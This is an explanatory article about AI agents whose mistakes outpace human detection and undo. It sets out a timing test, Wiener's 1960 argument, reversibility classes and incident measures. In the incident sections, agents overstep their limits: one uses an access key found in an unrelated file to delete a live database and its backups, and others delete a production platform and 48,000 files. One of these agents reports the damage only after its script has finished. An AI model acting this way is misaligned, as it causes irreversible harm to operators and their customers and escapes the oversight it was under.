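# When AI agents make mistakes faster than people can notice and undo them

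## Why a change that can be undone may still become permanent

AI agents are AI systems that use software tools to take actions such as editing files, updating databases, sending messages and making payments. Many of these actions can be undone, for example through a version history, a backup or a refund, but undoing them helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose an agent overwrites a customer's address with a wrong one. If someone restores the old address within a few hours, before the parcel ships, no harm follows. Once the parcel has left for the wrong house, restoring the address still corrects the database but no longer helps the customer. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a study covering 536 tools that agents use, therefore concludes that an undo command is not enough reason to let an agent act alone.

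*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in information from its environment, reasons over it with some autonomy, and acts toward goals that a user has set. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, adds that the agent works in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. This loop causes the timing problem because, unless someone has built in an approval step, the agent starts its next action without waiting for a person to look at the last one.

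An instance is one running copy of an agent. An organisation can start hundreds of instances from the same model, with the same instructions and tools, and all the instances it runs on the same kind of work make up its fleet. A fault in something they have in common, such as an ambiguous line in the instructions, can cause a shared mistake, in which many of them go wrong in the same way.

### From the first wrong change to the last repair

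Whether a mistake stays reversible depends on two lengths of time. Exposure time, D, runs from the first wrong change until every affected instance has stopped. It consists of the time to detect the mistake, which ends when a person notices or an alarm signals that something is wrong, and the time to decide what to do and make the stop take effect everywhere. The reversal window, W, is the time after a change during which someone can still undo it with acceptable effort and expense. The table shows an invented mistake over one morning, with a reversal window of four hours.

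| Clock | Event | Time since first wrong change |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | An instance makes the first wrong change | 0 |
| 10:30 | An employee recognises that something is wrong | 1 h 30 min (time to detect) |
| 10:50 | The employee's manager decides to stop the fleet | 1 h 50 min |
| 11:00 | The last affected instance stops | 2 h (D) |
| 12:15 | Staff finish repairing the wrong changes | 3 h 15 min |
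| 13:00 | The window for the first wrong change closes | 4 h (W) |

The basic test is whether D + R < W, where R is the time the repair takes. Here D + R is 3 hours 15 minutes, which leaves 45 minutes to spare.

The formula is conservative because each change has its own window. A wrong change made at 10:45, for example, stays reversible until 14:45. An operator who fails the test therefore gradually loses the ability to undo the changes. If the fleet had run until 15:00, D would have been six hours, and the wrong changes from the first two hours (D minus W) would already have been permanent when the last instance stopped. The later ones would still have been reversible, but their windows would have closed one after another while the staff worked.

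Engineers in chemical plants and refineries make the same comparison. *Process Safety Time*, from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines the term as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety mechanism does nothing. The mechanism should be quick enough even under worst-case conditions. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) covers automatic protections, such as a sensor that shuts a valve. It adds up the response times of the sensor, the decision logic and the valve, and requires the total to stay below the process safety time. The times needed to detect a problem in a fleet of agents, decide what to do and stop the fleet add up in the same way. A common rule of thumb allows the total no more than half of the available time. Dearden finds that figure somewhat arbitrary and would rather set the margin by how much the equipment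 may slow down as it ages. Nobody has such ageing data for a fleet of agents, but the worst-case principle still applies, because D measured on a weekday afternoon is a poor guide to D on a Sunday night.

Agents are a harder case in one respect, because stopping a fleet in time doesn't undo the wrong changes it has already made, whereas closing a valve in time prevents the accident. This is why the condition needs R. The starting time is also hard to establish. Dearden starts the clock when a reading crosses the sensor's limit, because the moment of the original failure may be impossible to determine. For agents, the clock has to start at the first wrong change, because that is when the first window opens. D is an estimate until people work out when that change happened, which they usually do only after the event.

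The test doesn't help when W is zero, because there is no time to undo the action. An email containing someone's medical record discloses it on arrival, and deleting a file that has no backup is permanent. Wang and colleagues list a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in about nine seconds, together with the backups that would have made it possible to undo the deletion. No response is fast enough for such actions, so any control, including human review, has to come before them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that a person "in the loop" has no meaningful control if they arrive after the consequential change.

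A single change can also have several windows. If an agent lowers a price from £90 to £9 by mistake, the shop can correct the price at any time, but it can cancel orders only until the parcels leave, and it cannot make customers forget the offer. Shi and DiFranzo describe a similar case in software work, where a rollback restores the code but a message the agent sent remains public. The operator therefore has to apply the test to each effect that matters, because a figure for W taken from the database's backup policy would cover only the effect that is easiest to undo.

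### Two effects of speed

The obvious effect of speed is that agents make more wrong changes before people stop them. The number of wrong changes is their rate times D, so a fleet that works ten times as fast leaves ten times as many, even if people notice and react as quickly as before. This lengthens R, because someone has to find and reverse more changes, so even with D and W unchanged, it can use up a margin that looked comfortable.

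Speed can also shorten the time in which a change can be fully undone. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, existing authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outside party that has seen, received or acted on the change. An operator can arrange the record and the authority before the agent starts, but the third condition becomes less likely to hold with every minute, at a rate that depends on who else uses the data. If a colleague opens a shared spreadsheet each morning, the operator has all night to correct a wrong entry made in the afternoon. If another program reads the spreadsheet every ten seconds and places orders from it, the operator has at most ten seconds to correct the entry before the program reads it.

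*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) names three ways a single error can have effects beyond where it began. In contamination, the agent keeps a faulty state and uses it again. In a cascade, one error influences several later events. In external impact, the consequences remain even after someone restores the original state. All three take time, but less when the agents and the programs downstream are faster.

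An undo command often still works after the window has closed, but using it can destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on text files. An agent edited a file, another writer then changed a different paragraph, and the researchers restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the other writer's work in all four versions of the file they tried. A more careful procedure, which removed only the agent's edit, preserved the later work. When both edits fell on the same line, that procedure left the file unchanged, in effect leaving the problem for a person to resolve. These trials were small and staged, so they give no estimate of how often the problem arises in practice, but they show why the definition of W includes the words "at an acceptable cost".

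Kostis Kaffes, a computer scientist at Columbia University, warns that people may need hours or days to notice an agent's mistake. In *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, Kaffes therefore advises organisations to record what changed, which agent changed it and who relied on the change afterwards. Few systems seem able to act on such a record. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, describes rollback as the rarest capability in the field, and undoing outside effects such as payments as rarer still.

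### Wiener's argument of 1960

The idea that speed alone can defeat human control is much older than AI agents. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore step in and change its course whenever they like.

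Wiener's reply holds even if machines are no cleverer than their makers. Machines already worked far faster than people on a limited range of tasks, and people might not understand how a machine had done a task until long after it had finished. They could still criticize the machine in theory, but too late to matter. Wiener argued that to prevent disaster, our understanding of a machine must keep pace with its performance. He gave the example of a car, which may hit a wall before the driver can react to the danger and brake, even if the driver has good eyes and the brakes work.

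Wiener wrote that human action is feedback action: people steer by observing the results of what they do. A control that would change a machine's course is useless to someone who does not know when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient cannot stand because the body sends back no information about its position. Similarly, an operator who has a perfect off switch but no timely information about what the machine is doing may not know when to use the switch until it is too late.

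The bottle factory is the example closest to a fleet of agents. Its program aims to maximize productivity, and the owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Each bottle does little harm, the factory need not run unusually fast, and the owner could halt it on any day of those six months. Nearly all of the exposure time is time to detect, whereas the driver loses the decisive seconds between seeing the wall and stopping the car.

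Wiener concluded that if an action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete, they had better be sure the purpose they gave the machine is the one they really want. He attributed much of the danger to a mismatch of time scales, and added that similar trouble arises whenever two controllers work together at very different speeds, whichever is faster.

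Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program Wiener had discussed, replied in *Science* that September. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and that any intentions it seems to have come from its programmer. This is an objection to Wiener's claim that machines can be original. It doesn't refute the timing argument, because the bottle factory does exactly what its program specifies. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) later judged that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. That may be a fair verdict on the computers of those two decades, but the timing argument applies wherever a machine acts faster than people can follow and its actions are hard to undo.

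More of the world's work now meets that condition. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), current institutions rest on the assumption that oversight at human speed is sufficient. Reid and colleagues say one possible failure of systems with many agents is that oversight saturates faster than people can intervene.

### An example fleet

A hypothetical fleet of 200 AI agent instances, each making 60 changes an hour, makes 12,000 changes an hour in total. If 1% are wrong, that is 120 wrong changes an hour. In this example, every change has a reversal window of four hours, because by then other people and programs have usually acted on it. Real windows vary widely.

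An employee who makes one change a minute with the same error rate makes one wrong change, perhaps two, in a two-hour exposure. The fleet makes 240, scattered among 24,000 changes. The first window closes two hours later, so staff who want to reverse every wrong change by then have 30 seconds for each, even if they already know which ones are wrong. If the exposure lasts three hours, they have one hour to reverse 360 wrong changes, or 10 seconds for each. After six hours there are 720 wrong changes, and 240 of them have become permanent before staff begin reversing any.

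Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has worked at a scale similar to two hundred instances under one person. In September 2026 it published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous result in number theory. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that one researcher and dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Averaged around the clock, that is about 49,000 lines an hour. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports 29,500 intermediate theorems, or nearly two a minute.

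The case is evidence only of scale, because Lean rejects faulty steps and a faulty line of proof does not send money to the wrong account. In a later experiment that Martin describes, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them.

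## Finding how long each change can still be undone

To apply the test D + R < W, an operator needs a value of W for every kind of action the agents can take. Finding these values takes four steps:

1. List the actions that the agents can take.
2. List the effects of each action, including effects outside the organisation.
3. For each effect, find out what would end the chance of undoing it, and how soon that could happen.
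4. Give the action the shortest window among its important effects.

Suppose an agent cancels a hotel guest's booking by mistake. The booking record changes, the room goes back on sale, the guest receives an automatic email, and a refund joins the batch that the hotel sends to its bank each evening. Staff can correct the record at any time, and they can remove the refund until the batch is sent. The guest may read the email within minutes, but an apology is usually enough to fix that. On a busy night, however, someone else may book the room within half an hour. Staff therefore have about half an hour to undo the cancellation.

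The operator should decide which effects are important before estimating how long each can be undone. Otherwise, the operator may be tempted to dismiss an effect because the time for undoing it is inconveniently short.

### Listing actions and effects

The list of actions is longer than the list of tools because one tool can do many things. A file tool may offer a preview that changes nothing, while a general database tool runs whatever command the agent writes. Waghmare and Sufi warn that even a database command beginning with SELECT, which normally only reads data, may have other effects because it can call functions. Their software treats any call it does not recognise as irreversible, which is a sensible default for an operator's list too.

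The tools' own descriptions are little help. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard with four optional hints that suppliers can use to mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat ("idempotent") or in contact with outside systems. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools on public MCP servers and found that 26% had no hints. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, 47% of the remaining tools had no hints.

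Even a complete set of hints would not be enough to estimate W, because the hints don't cover how to make up for an effect, or who can see it and when. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that outside services should declare whether each operation is reversible and supply the operation that reverses it. Until they do, the operator has to read each tool's documentation and try the undo procedure on test data.

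Shi and DiFranzo recommend describing undo by its effects rather than by the command. For instance, cancelling a tool call does not remove data that someone has already copied, so the list of effects should include everyone who receives the data and every program that reads it.

### Three ways a window ends

Some changes can be undone only for a fixed period. An email system may hold each message for 30 seconds so that the sender can cancel it, and a company may delete its backups after 30 days. The American ACH network carries wages and many bill payments between banks. According to Nacha, which sets the network's rules, the reversal of a wrong payment must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of settlement, when the banks exchange the money.

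The five-day window for reversals is a maximum. Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) permits reversals only for specific errors, and the recipient's bank need not process them. The bank may also send a reversal back if the account no longer holds enough money, so a recipient can end the window early by spending the money. Instant payments on the FedNow and RTP networks settle in seconds, and the sender cannot reverse them, only request a return, according to Lead Bank, a US bank that sells access to both networks. FedNow recipients can use the money within seconds, according to the Boston Fed's *FedNow® Service*.

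Other windows end at an event, such as a customer reading a message or a program using a wrong figure. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that works on two versions of a plan at once. One branch reserves a meeting room, and the other sends invitations that name the room. When the agent drops the first branch, it successfully cancels the reservation, but the guests still have invitations to a room that is no longer booked. In another example, a supplier acts on an offer before the company withdraws it. The company can retract the offer but cannot itself reverse what the supplier has done. They conclude that the only available protection is to control who sees an effect, and when.

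An operator cannot know in advance when such an event will happen, but past records may show how soon it usually does. For emails to customers, a cautious operator would set W at the time by which only a few customers, say 5%, have opened the message. The average opening time would be too long, because even if it is three hours, some customers open the message in the first minute.

Windows can also close gradually, as later work makes a change harder to undo. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) measured this in a simulation by sending an agent a correction at different points in a task and counting the completed steps it had to discard. The agent lost no steps if the correction came before it had taken any action that lacked an exact inverse. Just after the first such action, an agent that went back only as far as necessary lost 0.49 steps on average. The loss rose to 1.28 steps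 when the correction came about 90% of the way through the task, and to 2.10 after the agent had taken all the actions of this kind. An agent that restarted the task lost 5.33, 6.67 and 7.67 steps at the same three points. The study used simulated tools and a deterministic program in place of the language model, so the upward trend matters more than the exact numbers.

A gradual window has no natural end, so the operator has to choose one. For example, if the organisation is willing to spend ten minutes of staff time on each wrong change, W is the time after which a typical repair takes more than ten minutes of staff time.

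### Why parallel agents shorten windows

A fixed deadline doesn't change with the number of agents running. Windows that end at an event usually get shorter as more instances run, because each one could use the wrong data. Suppose each instance looks up a particular customer's record once every ten hours on average, at random times. With one instance running, a wrong entry in that record waits ten hours on average before an agent uses it. With the 200 instances in the example fleet, the average wait is ten hours divided by 200, or three minutes. Agents would use half of the wrong entries within about two minutes and 5% within nine seconds.

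Some changes become gradually harder to undo as later work accumulates, and running more instances of an agent shortens the time available because they produce more of that work. The best evidence comes from software development, where coding agents submit pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that a project's owners can merge into its code. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same project. The study also tested one overlapping pair from each of several hundred projects by trying to merge the two. The changes clashed in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products.

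The lower figure applies to a fleet that runs a single product, but each change in a fleet may overlap with many others. With three overlapping changes, the chance of at least one clash would be 1 − 0.802³, or about 48%, if the clashes were independent. They probably aren't, since some files are edited far more often than others.

When changes do clash, there may be many conflicts to resolve. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) simulated merging 107,026 agent pull requests into their projects' main code and found that 27.67% clashed with it, in an average of 11.36 places each. They included only unmerged pull requests, some of which may have been left unmerged because of clashes, so the rate for all agent changes could be lower. Larger pull requests clashed much more often. The rate was about 10% in a group with a median of two changed lines, compared with nearly 30% in a group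 with a median of 25.

Both studies measured how hard it is to add changes, whereas an operator wants to remove them. The results are still informative because version-control software reverts an old change by merging its opposite into the current code, and later edits to the same lines cause the same kind of conflict. Both studies also counted only conflicts in the text. Two changes can merge cleanly and still break the program together, so these counts probably understate how hard it is to separate parallel work.

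### Sorting actions into classes

Estimating a window for every action takes time, so a rough classification can show where to start. Waghmare and Sufi propose five Reversibility Classes. The classes distinguish restoration, which returns the exact earlier state, from compensation, a second action that makes up for a change without erasing it, such as a refund. Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers.

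| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Exact restoration | Act, then notify someone | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
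| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or effort without a clear limit | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | No action can recall the consequence or make up for it | Never act alone | 115 |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets all three conditions for exact restoration, which concern the record, the authority and outside parties. An audit log, for example, may supply the record but not the authority. If an action has several effects, the worst one determines its class. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

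The classes don't specify lengths of time, but an action's class can change once an outsider becomes involved. For example, a wrong price on a website is restorable until the first customer sees it. For the timing test, a class therefore describes an action just after it happens, and W is how long that class still applies.

Of the 203 tools above R0, 115 (57%) are in R4. This suggests that many tools that let agents change something make changes that no later action can repair. The percentage does not measure how often agents cause irreversible effects, because the registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it.

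The labels are also drafts, which Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. To check them, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. An AI system proposed 139 of these ratings, and Sufi approved them in batches. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient.

The review disagreed with the registry far more about restorable tools than about irreversible ones. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry calls restorable, and the review kept that label for only one. It moved 15 to compensable, 10 to hard to recover and five to irreversible. Of the 34 tools in the sample that the registry calls irreversible, 30 kept their label. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might observe a change or carry out the recovery, and some of the AI's suggestions were wrong. A single co-author approving an AI's suggestions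 is not an independent check, so the match rate doesn't measure the registry's accuracy. The disagreement is still a reason to treat "restorable" as a claim that needs testing.

Even a careful label may be wrong for a particular computer. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web form, closed the browser tab without saving and then reopened it. Text in a plain text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari, while text in a formatted-text editor was lost in all three. An operator therefore has to test recovery on the software their agents use.

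Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, leave the outside world unchanged. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, compensable actions have an acceptable remedy, and irreversible actions have neither. This use of "idempotent" is unusual and could mislead someone reading tool descriptions, because in the MCP hints it means that repeating an action has no further effect. Deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, so a deletion tool can be marked idempotent even though it destroys data.

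The two schemes also disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count an email sent to an outsider as irreversible, because nobody can take back what the recipient has learned. The right class depends on the mistake. A correction works well for a wrong meeting time, but not for an email that reveals someone's salary. An operator could treat sending correctable emails and sending confidential information as separate actions, or class both as irreversible if the agent cannot reliably tell them apart.

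Zhai and colleagues also calculate a reversibility ratio, ρ, the share of an agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible. They infer that a run of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions that are difficult or impossible to undo. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with nine reading tools and one email tool has a ratio of 0.9, but it may spend the whole day sending email. How often the agent uses each tool is a better guide than how many tools it has. If 5% of the example fleet's 12,000 hourly changes were emails, the fleet would send 600 an hour.

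### Saving the earlier state first

An operator can often move an action into a better class by saving the earlier state before the agent changes it. *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) builds this into the software that carries out an agent's actions. Before that software overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, a component called Chronicle stores a complete copy of the original, which a person can later restore with a command. Even a faulty agent cannot alter or destroy the stored copies.

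By default, Chronicle keeps at most 100 copies, each for no more than 30 days. For fast agents, the limit on the number of copies matters much more. If each new copy displaces the oldest, a single instance that makes 60 such changes an hour has copies from only the last 100 minutes. If all 200 instances of the example fleet shared one store, each copy would last 30 seconds. Fokou designed the software for one person's computer, so an operator who adopts the idea for a fleet has to calculate the limit from the fleet's speed. Keeping four hours of changes at 12,000 an hour requires room for 48,000 copies.

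Saved copies help only with things the operator controls. Fokou says Chronicle cannot reverse sent emails, published messages or calls to other companies' services, and recommends human approval for such irreversible actions. *Cordon* (2026), a related design, can roll back local changes, but once it has released outside effects, it treats them as something to compensate for rather than undo. Fokou's evaluation measured how well the software blocks harmful actions, not how reliably people can restore the copies. Only 27 of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* covers include any form of rollback.

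### Estimated windows for five actions

The table applies the four steps to common actions. The lengths marked "estimate" are rough illustrations that an operator should replace with local measurements.

| Action | What ends the window | Plausible length | What could lengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a shared file | Later edits to the same passage, or a person or program using the file | Hours to days with a few human users; minutes with many agents (estimate) | A saved copy, smaller edits, a separate working copy for each instance |
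| Delete database records | Loss of the last backup, or another program acting on the gap | Zero without a copy; with one, minutes to hours if other programs depend on the records, otherwise days to weeks (estimate) | Hiding records first and erasing them later, keeping backups longer |
| Email a customer | Delivery, if the content is confidential; otherwise the customer acting on it | Zero for confidential content; otherwise minutes to hours (estimate) | A delay before sending |
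| Make a payment | Settlement, a reversal deadline or the recipient spending the money | Seconds for instant payments; at most five banking days after settlement for ACH, under the rules of Nacha | A slower payment method, a later payment date |
| Publish a post | The first outsider reading or copying it | Seconds on a busy account; minutes to hours on a quiet one (estimate) | Saving it as a draft, showing it to colleagues first |

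The entry for database deletion assumes that someone has arranged a copy in advance, because a database's own rollback command may come too late. In the small database tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested, every update was final by the time the tool reported back to the agent, so a rollback command sent after that had nothing to undo.

Separate working copies of shared files keep one instance's mistake away from the others until someone merges the work. *Tracking State Footprints* recommends that outside services also offer such copies, with a merging step that shows conflicts. For emails, payments and posts, the operator gains time mainly by delaying when they reach anyone else.

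Where the table gives a range, the lower end is the safer value for W. A fleet that performs several kinds of action needs a separate test for each. If D is two hours and R is one hour, the fleet passes the test for deleted records whose backups are kept for a week and that have no dependent programs, but it fails for an email that customers act on within 20 minutes. Faster repair would not help with the email, because D alone is six times as long as the window.

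## Measuring how long mistakes go unnoticed

An operator can read documentation and test undo procedures to estimate the reversal window, W, before the agents do any real work. Exposure time, D, is harder to estimate in advance because it depends on how soon someone notices a mistake. The operator has to measure it using real or deliberately planted mistakes.

Companies that run large online services have the same problem when their software fails, and their engineers have developed standard measures for it. These measures also work for agents, but they cover only the failures somebody found, which is a serious weakness.

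### Four clocks and five timestamps

Incident management is the work of finding, stopping and repairing failures in a running service. Engineers who do this work commonly track four lengths of time. Definitions differ between companies, and the ones below fit the test D + R < W.

| Clock | Starts | Ends | Place in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | First wrong change | A person or an alarm recognises that something is wrong | First part of D |
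| Time to acknowledge | The alarm or report | Someone takes charge of the problem | Second part of D |
| Time to mitigate | First wrong change | Every affected instance has stopped | D |
| Time to recover | First wrong change | Staff have finished the repair | D + R |

The clocks require five timestamps: the first wrong change, the alarm or report, the moment someone takes charge, the last stop and the end of the repair. In the invented example, the mistake began at 09:00 and an employee recognised the problem at 10:30. If the employee took charge at once, the time to acknowledge was zero.

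Suppose instead that an alarm had gone off at 10:00 and nobody looked at it until 10:30. Time to detect would have been one hour and time to acknowledge half an hour. D would have been the same, but the operator would have needed someone to answer the alarm rather than a better alarm. This is why it helps to measure time to acknowledge from the alert, as the software vendor Hivel does.

Companies often report an average duration, such as MTTR. This stands for "mean time to recovery" or "mean time to repair", so two teams may use the same name for different measurements. ClickHouse, a database company, advises that defining the start and end consistently matters more than how the average is calculated.

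Stopping a mistake also doesn't necessarily remove its cause. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined failures at Microsoft. Faults in the code caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to code. Engineers under time pressure preferred quick measures, such as going back to an earlier version. Similarly, an operator who stops a fleet of agents ends the exposure, but if the faulty instruction is still there, the mistake will return when the fleet restarts.

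### Finding the first wrong change

The time of the first wrong change is usually the hardest of the five timestamps to establish. Logs record wrong changes the same way as right ones, and people often notice a later symptom rather than the change itself.

One example is the deletion of a database at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, gives a timeline for the evening of 26 February 2026 in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a state file listing what it has built.

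At about 10 p.m., Grigorev started work on a new computer without this file. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build duplicates. Grigorev noticed, cancelled the job and told the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder from his previous computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. At about 11 p.m., the agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which deleted the platform. Grigorev found out when he opened the course site and it was down.

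The time to detect depends on which of these events it is measured from. It is about an hour from the missing state file, but only minutes from the destroy command. The best starting point is probably the replacement of the state file, because that change put the real platform at risk and reversing it in time would have prevented the loss. However, Grigorev discovered the replacement only afterwards, and his timeline does not give a time for it. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to the set-up mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the article leaves out the replaced file.

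During an incident, staff can date only the earliest wrong change they have found. If they later find an earlier one, the start moves back, so the first estimate of D is a minimum. For a shared mistake, it is safer to find and date the cause. If a faulty instruction went live at 07:40, every change since then is suspect, even if the earliest known error dates from 09:00. Staff can date the cause only if the log records which version of the instructions, model and data each instance was using.

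### Three deletions by agents

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. This appears to be the nine-second deletion that Wang and colleagues list. The company's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the live database and its backups.

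Crane says he had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether Railway could recover the data. Some reports describe this as downtime, but by then his customers were working again from a three-month-old backup with large gaps. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Full recovery therefore took about three days.

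Part of that time was lost to a failure to acknowledge the problem. Railway told Chandler (*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, 2026) that much of the delay happened because a support engineer thought someone was already working on the request.

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most detailed account. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a copy of the project, and the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there, along with 7,332 files in the old copy, for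 a total of 55,550.

The agent told the developer what had happened only after the script had finished. The deletion also damaged the project's history, which was kept in Git. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer had no other current copy. The original Reddit post has since disappeared, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

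| Failure | Length of the act | Time to notice | Time to recover | What decided recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | One command; duration unknown | Probably minutes | 23 to 24 hours | A saved copy that only staff at Amazon's cloud service could see |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | 9 seconds | At most 10 minutes | About three days for the full data | Copies that Railway still held |
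| Developer's project, September 2026 | 103 seconds | When the script ended and the agent reported it | No known recovery | No current copy elsewhere |

The figure for DataTalks.Club is a range because Grigorev's account is slightly inconsistent. In his timeline, the deletion happened at about 11 p.m. and the database was restored at about 10 p.m. the next day, but he writes in the text that it was restored exactly 24 hours after the deletion.

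The table excludes a fourth alleged case because the broadcaster, TV4, found that no AI was involved. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) repeated a claim that the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* had heard from unnamed sources. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion and that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again.

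### Why surviving copies mattered more than quick detection

All three deletions had ended before anyone could react, so a faster alarm would have made little difference. Someone watching the developer's files could in principle have interrupted the script, but it was deleting an average of about 470 live files a second. If it ran at a steady rate, it would have deleted more than 9,000 files even if someone had stopped it after 20 seconds.

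The developer seems to have learned of the mistake at least as quickly as the two founders did, yet had the worst outcome. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS recovered because their hosting companies had copies that the customers could not see. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* describes a similar case, in which an agent deleted more than 15,000 family photos without sending them to the computer's Trash folder. Standard recovery tools failed, but Apple's support staff helped the owner restore the photos through a feature of iCloud Drive, Apple's online storage.

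When an act ends by itself, the operator should compare W with the time from the act to the end of the repair. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explains that customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. In the PocketOS case, the agent sent its command through the API, the interface that programs use, where deletions took effect immediately. Crane reacted within ten minutes, which would have been fast enough with a 48-hour window. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48 hours.

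PocketOS could not have planned on the recovery it got. Another Railway customer lost a volume through the API on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told the customer that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway kept separate disaster backups, according to Abdelwahab, but a customer who relied on its documented rules would have had to set W at zero. An operator should count only copies that staff have found and restored in a test. An automatic process now restores Grigorev's database every night and checks that it can be read.

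Each of these cases involved one agent, so none shows how long a shared mistake can spread through a fleet of many instances before someone notices. The mistakes were also unusually easy to notice, because a missing database stops a business from working. The ten minutes at PocketOS is therefore a poor estimate of how long an operator would take to detect an error that doesn't interrupt the business, such as a wrong delivery address.

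### How people find less obvious mistakes

Chen and colleagues look more broadly at how people detect failures in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services, which give customers access to models such as GPT-4. They compare hundreds of thousands of incidents in these services between June 2020 and February 2024 with the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

| Measure | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
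|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, rather than monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

People therefore reported almost three times as large a share of the incidents in the AI services, even though the monitors there also raised more false alarms. Chen and colleagues explain that nearly half of the AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and that many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. They add that users often had to report invalid answers themselves.

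Mitigation took about 72% longer in the AI services. The study links the extra time to incidents reported by people, many of which passed between teams before reaching the right one. The services also differ in age and complexity, so the comparison cannot show how much of the extra time this explains.

One monitor in the study raises a serious incident when more than 4% of a service's calls to other services have failed over the past 60 minutes. In the example fleet, a wrong change is usually a call that succeeds, such as saving a valid address for the wrong customer, so the monitor would not count it as a failure. Even if the monitor counted every wrong change, the fleet's 1% error rate would be too low to trigger an incident.

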